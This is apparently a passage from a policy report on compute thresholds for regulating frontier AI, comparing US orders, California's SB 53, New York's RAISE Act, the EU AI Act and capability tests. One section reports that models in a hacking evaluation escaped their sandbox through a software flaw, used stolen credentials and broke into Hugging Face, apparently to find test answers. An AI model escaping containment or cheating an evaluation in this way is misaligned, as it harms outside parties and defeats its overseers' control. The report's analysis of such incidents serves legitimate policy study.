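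The compute needed for inference also limits the danger. A company that needs a hundred times the inference compute for each task can run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips, so a skill that depends on heavy inference spreads slowly. This somewhat reduces the risk of mass unemployment, but it reduces the risk from hacking less, because an attacker may need only one exploit that works.

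Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. He admits that this would make the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear. Ho and colleagues report that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their late-2025 study was a reasoning model, so the lower threshold would in practice apply to almost any capable model. It would also cover far more companies than the order did, because a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups can afford.

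Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. Ord convincingly objects to this kind of rule because the total would depend on how people use a model as well as how a company built it. A customer can decide to use more inference compute long after the developer has filed its report.

Defenders of the threshold can still argue that training compute is a useful first screen, and even *Beyond Training*, a paper about governing inference, accepts this. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large clusters that governments already watch. That could be true of running thousands of copies of a model at once, but not of a single task, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

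### Learning from another model

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from one correct next token at a time. In distillation, a small "student" model can learn from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to all the possible next tokens. These probabilities might show, for instance, that two words fit almost equally well and a third would be absurd. The student gets more information from each token, so it needs fewer tokens. If a developer can see only the teacher's text, the student can train on that instead.

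Distillation can save a very large share of training compute. Epoch AI describes DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment with a smaller saving, in which the best students matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute. They estimate a saving of up to tenfold, but warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure it.

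The student's total looks small because the usual count includes only the student's own training. Suppose a company does the following:

- trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations;
- uses 10^24 more to have it produce outputs for the student;
- trains the student on them with 10^25.

The student's ordinary total is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's threshold. If the other two amounts also count, the total is 2.11 × 10^26.

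The order did not mention distillation. The EU's AI Act goes a little further, because one of its recitals counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total. That would include the 10^24 operations in the example, but it is unclear whether it would include the teacher's own training, which used by far the most compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two possible remedies. The first is to cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own training compute. This would include a hobbyist's tiny model trained on a covered chatbot's answers. The second is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that learned from others, to 10^25 operations in the US. This would apply a single estimate of the compute saved to every case, although measured savings vary more than tenfold.

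Counting the teacher's compute also requires someone to know the figure. Microsoft used text from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train phi-4, a small model, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute. A workable rule might always count the compute a company uses to generate training data, and count the teacher's own training only if the same company controls both models. That rule would spare hobbyists, but it would also miss companies that train on a rival's outputs.

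Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach existing abilities with less compute, but not go beyond the best model it has to learn from. Somebody must still train that model first, probably with a great deal of compute. Under the order, a company had to report a teacher model above the threshold even if it kept the model for internal use, because the duty depended on training, not release. The government should therefore have learned about the teacher model, but not how many smaller models had gained its abilities through distillation or who had them.

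Developers can also reuse a trained model directly, by adding untrained parameters to it and continuing the training. Pistillo and Villalobos call this model expansion and estimate that it reduces training compute by 20 to 76 per cent. They would lower the US threshold for such models to between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. A company would then need to know which techniques it had used and how regulators classified them to work out which threshold applied, so counting operations would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

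### Training after pretraining

When the EU was drafting the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models has since accounted for a growing share.

Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o with additional training that used less than 10 per cent as much compute as the original pretraining. o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answered. DeepSeek disclosed more about R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining of its base model. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent.

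Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of model capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, though that doesn't prove they caused it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a separate finding that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer.

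No leading company publishes what share of compute this training now takes. Epoch estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pretraining compute would match it within half a year, so the growth had to slow soon. Transformer reported later that year that effective post-training was becoming comparable in cost to pretraining. If so, post-training may now take around half of total training compute for some leading models, but that is a guess.

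The order's phrase "trained using" fairly clearly covered the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, because both change a model's parameters, which is what training means. In its proposed rule, the Commerce Department explicitly counted fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos, reading only the order, thought its coverage was unclear. It is less clear whether the phrase covered computation that supports training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and learns from them, often after a second model, called a reward model, grades them. Generating the attempts is part of the training procedure, so that compute ought to count. The case for counting the compute used to build the reward model is weaker, and Epoch says that existing rules miss it.

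The order gave every operation the same weight, so even a count of all training operations, including those for reasoning, could understate a model's capability. A model with 5 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 5 × 10^24 of reasoning training would total 5.5 × 10^25, a little over half the threshold. Epoch roughly estimates that reasoning techniques replace nine-tenths of the pretraining a model would otherwise need. If so, this model would perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold.

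Pistillo and Villalobos worried about the opposite error, a rule that counts trivial changes. Fine-tuning usually costs less than 1 per cent of the original training, and when they wrote, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute already used. The figure comes from a scaling law. In DeepMind's Chinchilla results, they reasoned, a 2 per cent improvement in loss is the smallest that researchers can reliably distinguish from chance, and it takes 14.4 per cent more compute:

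0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

This rule would have exempted nearly everyone who adapts a published model. But it depends on extra training working like more pretraining, and o1 is a strong counterexample. If Epoch's estimate is right, the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 was below 15 per cent, so the rule would have exempted one of the most important advances of 2024. A better exemption would cover small adaptations by outsiders but not a developer's own reasoning training.

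California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the original was already covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU's recital is broader, counting the operations used in everything a developer does before deployment to enhance a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. The EU approach is the better starting point, though neither rule measures how much each operation contributes.

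### Why the largest runs may still lead

Large developers can use all four of these routes too. A company with a hundred thousand chips can use better algorithms, distil its own larger models and spend heavily on reinforcement learning. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right, such a company also gains more from new methods than developers with less compute. Among equally skilled developers, more compute should still mean a better model.

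Mertens and colleagues found that training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the best model of 2022–23 and the best of 2024–25, or roughly 80- to 175-fold using Epoch's lower estimates for GPT-4.5. In the same data, over about the same period, the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 operations to 2.5 × 10^21. It fell nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

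A threshold that covers the first model with a dangerous skill can therefore soon miss other models with the same skill. Suppose a company reaches the skill with slightly more than 10^26 operations and has to report its model. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, another company could reach the same skill a year later with about 10^25 operations, and a third could do so the year after for about $1.4 million. Neither would have to report its model, although the skill would be just as dangerous and more people would have it.

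Transformer defends thresholds because testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be slow and expensive for start-ups. It describes a threshold that slowly rises, so that only a handful of the largest developers ever have to comply and regulators stay focused on the frontier. But the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models with the ability that originally caused concern.

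## Other ways to decide which models are covered

A government that wants to cover dangerous models could lower the order's threshold, tie it to the largest training run so far, consider the size of the company, or test what each model can do. Since Trump revoked the order, California and New York have kept the 10^26-operation threshold, while his administration has turned to classified tests of hacking ability.

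### Laws that kept 10^26

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued an export rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, that used the same threshold to impose a much stricter requirement. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations to much of the world, unless the weights were public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

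California then adopted the same threshold in a law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law specifies, as the order did not, that this total includes the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes that a developer makes after the original training run. It applies once a company starts training such a model, so a company can tell from its own plans whether it will be covered.

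The California Legislature's *CA SB53* has two tiers of requirements. Every developer of a frontier model must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, which would have closed part of the gap the order left. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE and SB 53 place duties only on developers. It gives the deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours under RAISE and 15 days under SB 53.

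Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as inspired by SB 53, but the two laws may not use the same threshold.

Reusing the number lets a company check its models against both California's and New York's thresholds with one count of operations. But legislators knew it would miss some models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

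California also now needs a new law to change its threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset its compute thresholds from 2027 and kept the original ones if the agency did nothing. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust its definitions, but the legislature removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster start requires a two-thirds vote or some special route (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

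### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service for fetching software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

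Anthropic's McCandlish blamed reliance on 10^26 alone for leaving this incident outside regulation, as 凤凰网 reported.

SB 53's rules on which incidents count, rather than its compute threshold, seem to explain why the hack did not have to be reported. According to KQED, the law requires a report only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but again excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state concluded the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. "Threshold" could refer to compute or to harm here, but the rules KQED describes are enough to explain the state's conclusion.

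OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved. If all of them were below 10^26 operations, McCandlish is right that the threshold excluded them. But SB 53 would have exempted the incident even with a threshold of 10^20. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill also used 10^26 and differed from SB 53 mainly in what it required of developers.

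A lower threshold might have brought more of OpenAI's models under California's law without making the company report this hack. The EU's rules partly support this, because their threshold is a tenth of California's and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that their duty to report such incidents also has important limits. The paper urges regulators to read the Act in light of its purpose, so that similar incidents do not go unreported.

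The incident changed the politics in California. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI was now asking for a tougher version of a law it had opposed. Newsom ordered a review in September, and four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden. The results came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that California should:

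- set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving companies to write their own;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting and be able to order an emergency shutdown;
- have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

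Covering "all AI companies" avoids choosing a threshold, but it would be hard to justify requiring independent testing at every stage of training from a three-person firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices. The legislature will need some way to exempt such firms, and compute and revenue are the obvious criteria because the state already uses both.

### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as test results or number of users. The US order provided for neither. Under the EU rule, a developer can calculate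 in advance whether the presumption applies, but it cannot be sure that the Commission won't designate a model below the threshold. This makes the rule harder to avoid by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that US rules use a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, attacked the idea in October, when a bill he attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He wrote in a post that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

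Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundred times below the 10^27 associated with leading models, so it would cover developers of much weaker ones. He also argued that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms can, so the rule could help the companies it was supposed to restrain.

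The comparison with 10^27 is questionable. The largest publicly identified training run, Grok 4's, used about half that many operations. Four days later, McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. At least one leading company has therefore trained frontier models with less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold.

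The argument about cost is stronger. At the price and efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million in 2023. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same run costs about $5 million now and will cost half that by early 2029. Plenty of start-ups can raise $5 million, which partly justifies the word "eventually".

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals, but not to the complaint about fixed costs, because a company with thousands of employees can report on five more models far more easily than a company with thirty can report on one.

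How well Sacks's objection holds depends on how the bill defines a large developer. Sacks would be right if the definition were based on compute alone. But under a revenue test like SB 53's, set at $500 million, a start-up could train models at 10^25 operations for years without any duty. The objection is stronger against the EU's rule, which applies to developers of any size, than against Anthropic's proposal, which covers only large developers.

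### A threshold tied to the largest run

A regulator could also cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The largest is now Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning forecast a steep rise in the number of models above any fixed threshold, but they expected a rule of this kind to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing for that steady number, and start-ups would stay exempt as computing became cheaper.

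The trouble is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for a dangerous skill falls. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year, in line with Epoch AI's long-run average, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given skill threefold a year. A skill that now requires exactly the threshold amount will, a year later, require

(1 ÷ 3) ÷ 5 = 1/15

of the new threshold, and after two years 1/225. Such a rule follows the leading projects well, but stops covering a dangerous skill at about the time when many more developers can produce it.

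A developer would also have trouble knowing whether its model was covered, since the threshold would depend on a competitor's confidential training total. The regulator would have to collect the totals in confidence and publish a threshold, perhaps once a year, that applied to runs started afterwards. Even then, one company could raise the threshold for everyone. If xAI trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and every other model in this report's table of estimates would drop out, regardless of its capabilities. A company with several models just above the threshold might even free them from regulation by training one much larger model, although that would be expensive.

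The AI diffusion rule used a different kind of relative test, which exempted closed models less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download. The reasoning was that restricting these models would achieve little if foreign buyers could get a better one for free. The test makes sense for an export control, but it would be a poor way to choose which models to monitor, because releasing a dangerous open model would end the monitoring of closed models with the same abilities.

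### Criteria based on the company

Committee amendments to California's SB 53 added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to the existing compute threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California Assembly analysis. The final version raised the figure to $500 million. A company knows its previous year's revenue before it plans a training run, and that revenue doesn't depend on how operations are counted. SB 53 also includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by moving its model into a subsidiary.

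Revenue is an imperfect test because a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. A start-up with $3 billion in funding and no product could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still be in SB 53's lighter tier.

A proposed ballot initiative, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, takes a broader view of size. Its criteria are:

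- a valuation above $10 billion, if AI is a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services;
- training that uses more than 10^26 operations, or a figure that a new commission sets;
- more than 500 staff working on AI.

It also has a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems. Without this requirement, the criteria might cover a large retailer whose website uses AI to recommend shoes.

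Of these measures, research spending seems the closest to what a regulator wants to know. It includes the experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning that a count for a single model can leave out. OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, so GPT-5 would have ranked as at least as important under a spending test. But companies have some freedom over what they call AI research, especially if they sell many other things.

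How a law combines company size with compute matters more than the exact figures. SB 53's heavier tier applies only to developers that have both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the revenue test can exempt companies but can't add efficient models that a rich developer trained with less compute. A law could instead use size to identify developers and then cover all of their significant models. Anthropic's proposal partly does this by applying a lower compute threshold to large developers.

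A company's accounts don't show whether a particular model is dangerous. This hardly matters for tracking a few leading developers, because an official who already deals with a company can ask about all its models. The system would miss small developers, as the order's general threshold did.

### Testing what the model can do

Newsom's 2024 veto message gave the basic argument for looking at abilities. A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models, Newsom wrote, could give the public "a false sense of security". Trump's order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no count of operations at all. It works as follows:

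1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

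Participation is voluntary, and the order bars using this part of it to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service says the system could leave gaps because major developers might decline, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find problems. It also notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers aware of this may not feel entirely free to refuse. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) goes further and calls the system "de facto" licensing.

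The 2023 order's definition in section 3(k) also depended on dangerous abilities, but the two orders differ in almost every other respect.

| | Section 3(k) of the 2023 order | The 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, and other serious risks | Cyber capabilities |
| Size and breadth | Tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses | No condition |
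| Pass mark | None | A benchmark score |
| Public? | Yes | No |
| Who decides | Nobody named | The Director of the NSA |
| Consequence | Reports required, but triggered by compute | Voluntary access for the government |

The 2026 order's definition handles small models better. A 7-billion-parameter model with exceptional hacking skills would have too few parameters to fall under section 3(k), but the NSA could designate it under the 2026 order. However, a model that helps a novice make a pathogen but is bad at hacking would qualify under the weapons example in section 3(k) if it were large enough, but not under the 2026 order.

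Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot train a model to fail them or adjust it until it scores just below the pass mark. But classification also prevents an honest developer from working out in advance whether its model is covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises that an intelligence agency will make the decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House said the framework had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not say which models it covered.

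A developer can avoid a voluntary capability test by not submitting its model, and can evade a compulsory one by training a dangerous skill out of the model before the test and restoring it later.

The larger drawback of benchmarks is that they need a model to test, whereas the 2023 order required companies to report planned training. A developer can test partly trained versions, and the 2026 order allows for this by referring to models "under development". But the last stages of reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability in a short time, so an early version's low score may be a poor guide to the finished model.

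The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for capability tests because the models escaped during an evaluation of the ability that the 2026 order measures. A rule that requires precautions only after a model scores highly would have taken effect too late, since the test itself led to the damage. Developers need a way to judge, before testing begins, whether to strengthen the sandbox. They can use a forecast based on compute and on similar models, even if it is wrong fairly often.

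SB 53 combines compute and capability thresholds. Compute determines which developers must have a safety framework. Under the amendments that the California Assembly describes, developers also had to set their own capability thresholds, disclose when a model crossed one, and record what they did in response. This fits the test to the model but lets the company choose the threshold. The November review would have the state set standards instead.

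### Three imagined models under each rule

The differences are easier to see with the same three models throughout:

- **A huge, mediocre model.** A company with revenue of $2 billion trains a language model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It is unimpressive at everything, including hacking and biology.
- **An efficient, dangerous model.** A start-up with revenue of $40 million trains a language model with 100 billion parameters and 2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $10 million. It can break into well-defended networks.
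- **A small biological model.** A start-up with no revenue trains a model on DNA, including the genomes of dangerous viruses, with 2 × 10^23 operations. An expert could use it to make a virus spread more easily.

| Rule | When the developer can tell | Huge, mediocre | Efficient, dangerous | Small, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order's interim conditions | Before training | Yes | No | Yes |
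| SB 53 | Before training | Yes | No | No |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Before training, for the presumption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's 10^25 for large developers | Before training | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A tenth of the largest run | When the regulator publishes the figure | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | From last year's accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Section 3(k) | After testing | No | Yes | No |
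| The 2026 order | After the NSA decides | No | Probably, if submitted | No |
| Standards for all AI companies | Immediately | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule that covers everyone is the only one that includes both dangerous models. Only the two definitions based on ability exclude the mediocre model, whose developer can most easily afford a report.

If a large company, rather than a start-up, trained the efficient model, Anthropic's proposal and the revenue test would cover it. SB 53 still would not, because its definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26 operations regardless of the developer. A large company could plausibly train such a model, since many of Anthropic's recent models are below that number. This possibility is also the best argument for Anthropic's proposal, which would cover capable models at companies that already have staff to deal with regulators.

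Lowering the general threshold far enough to include the biological model would be impractical, because at 10^23 operations the rule would also cover GPT-3, a model from 2020, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The 2023 order avoided this problem by giving biological models their own threshold, but none of the later rules in the table does the same. A duty to report any model trained on restricted pathogen data would also cover the biological model, without covering small language models.
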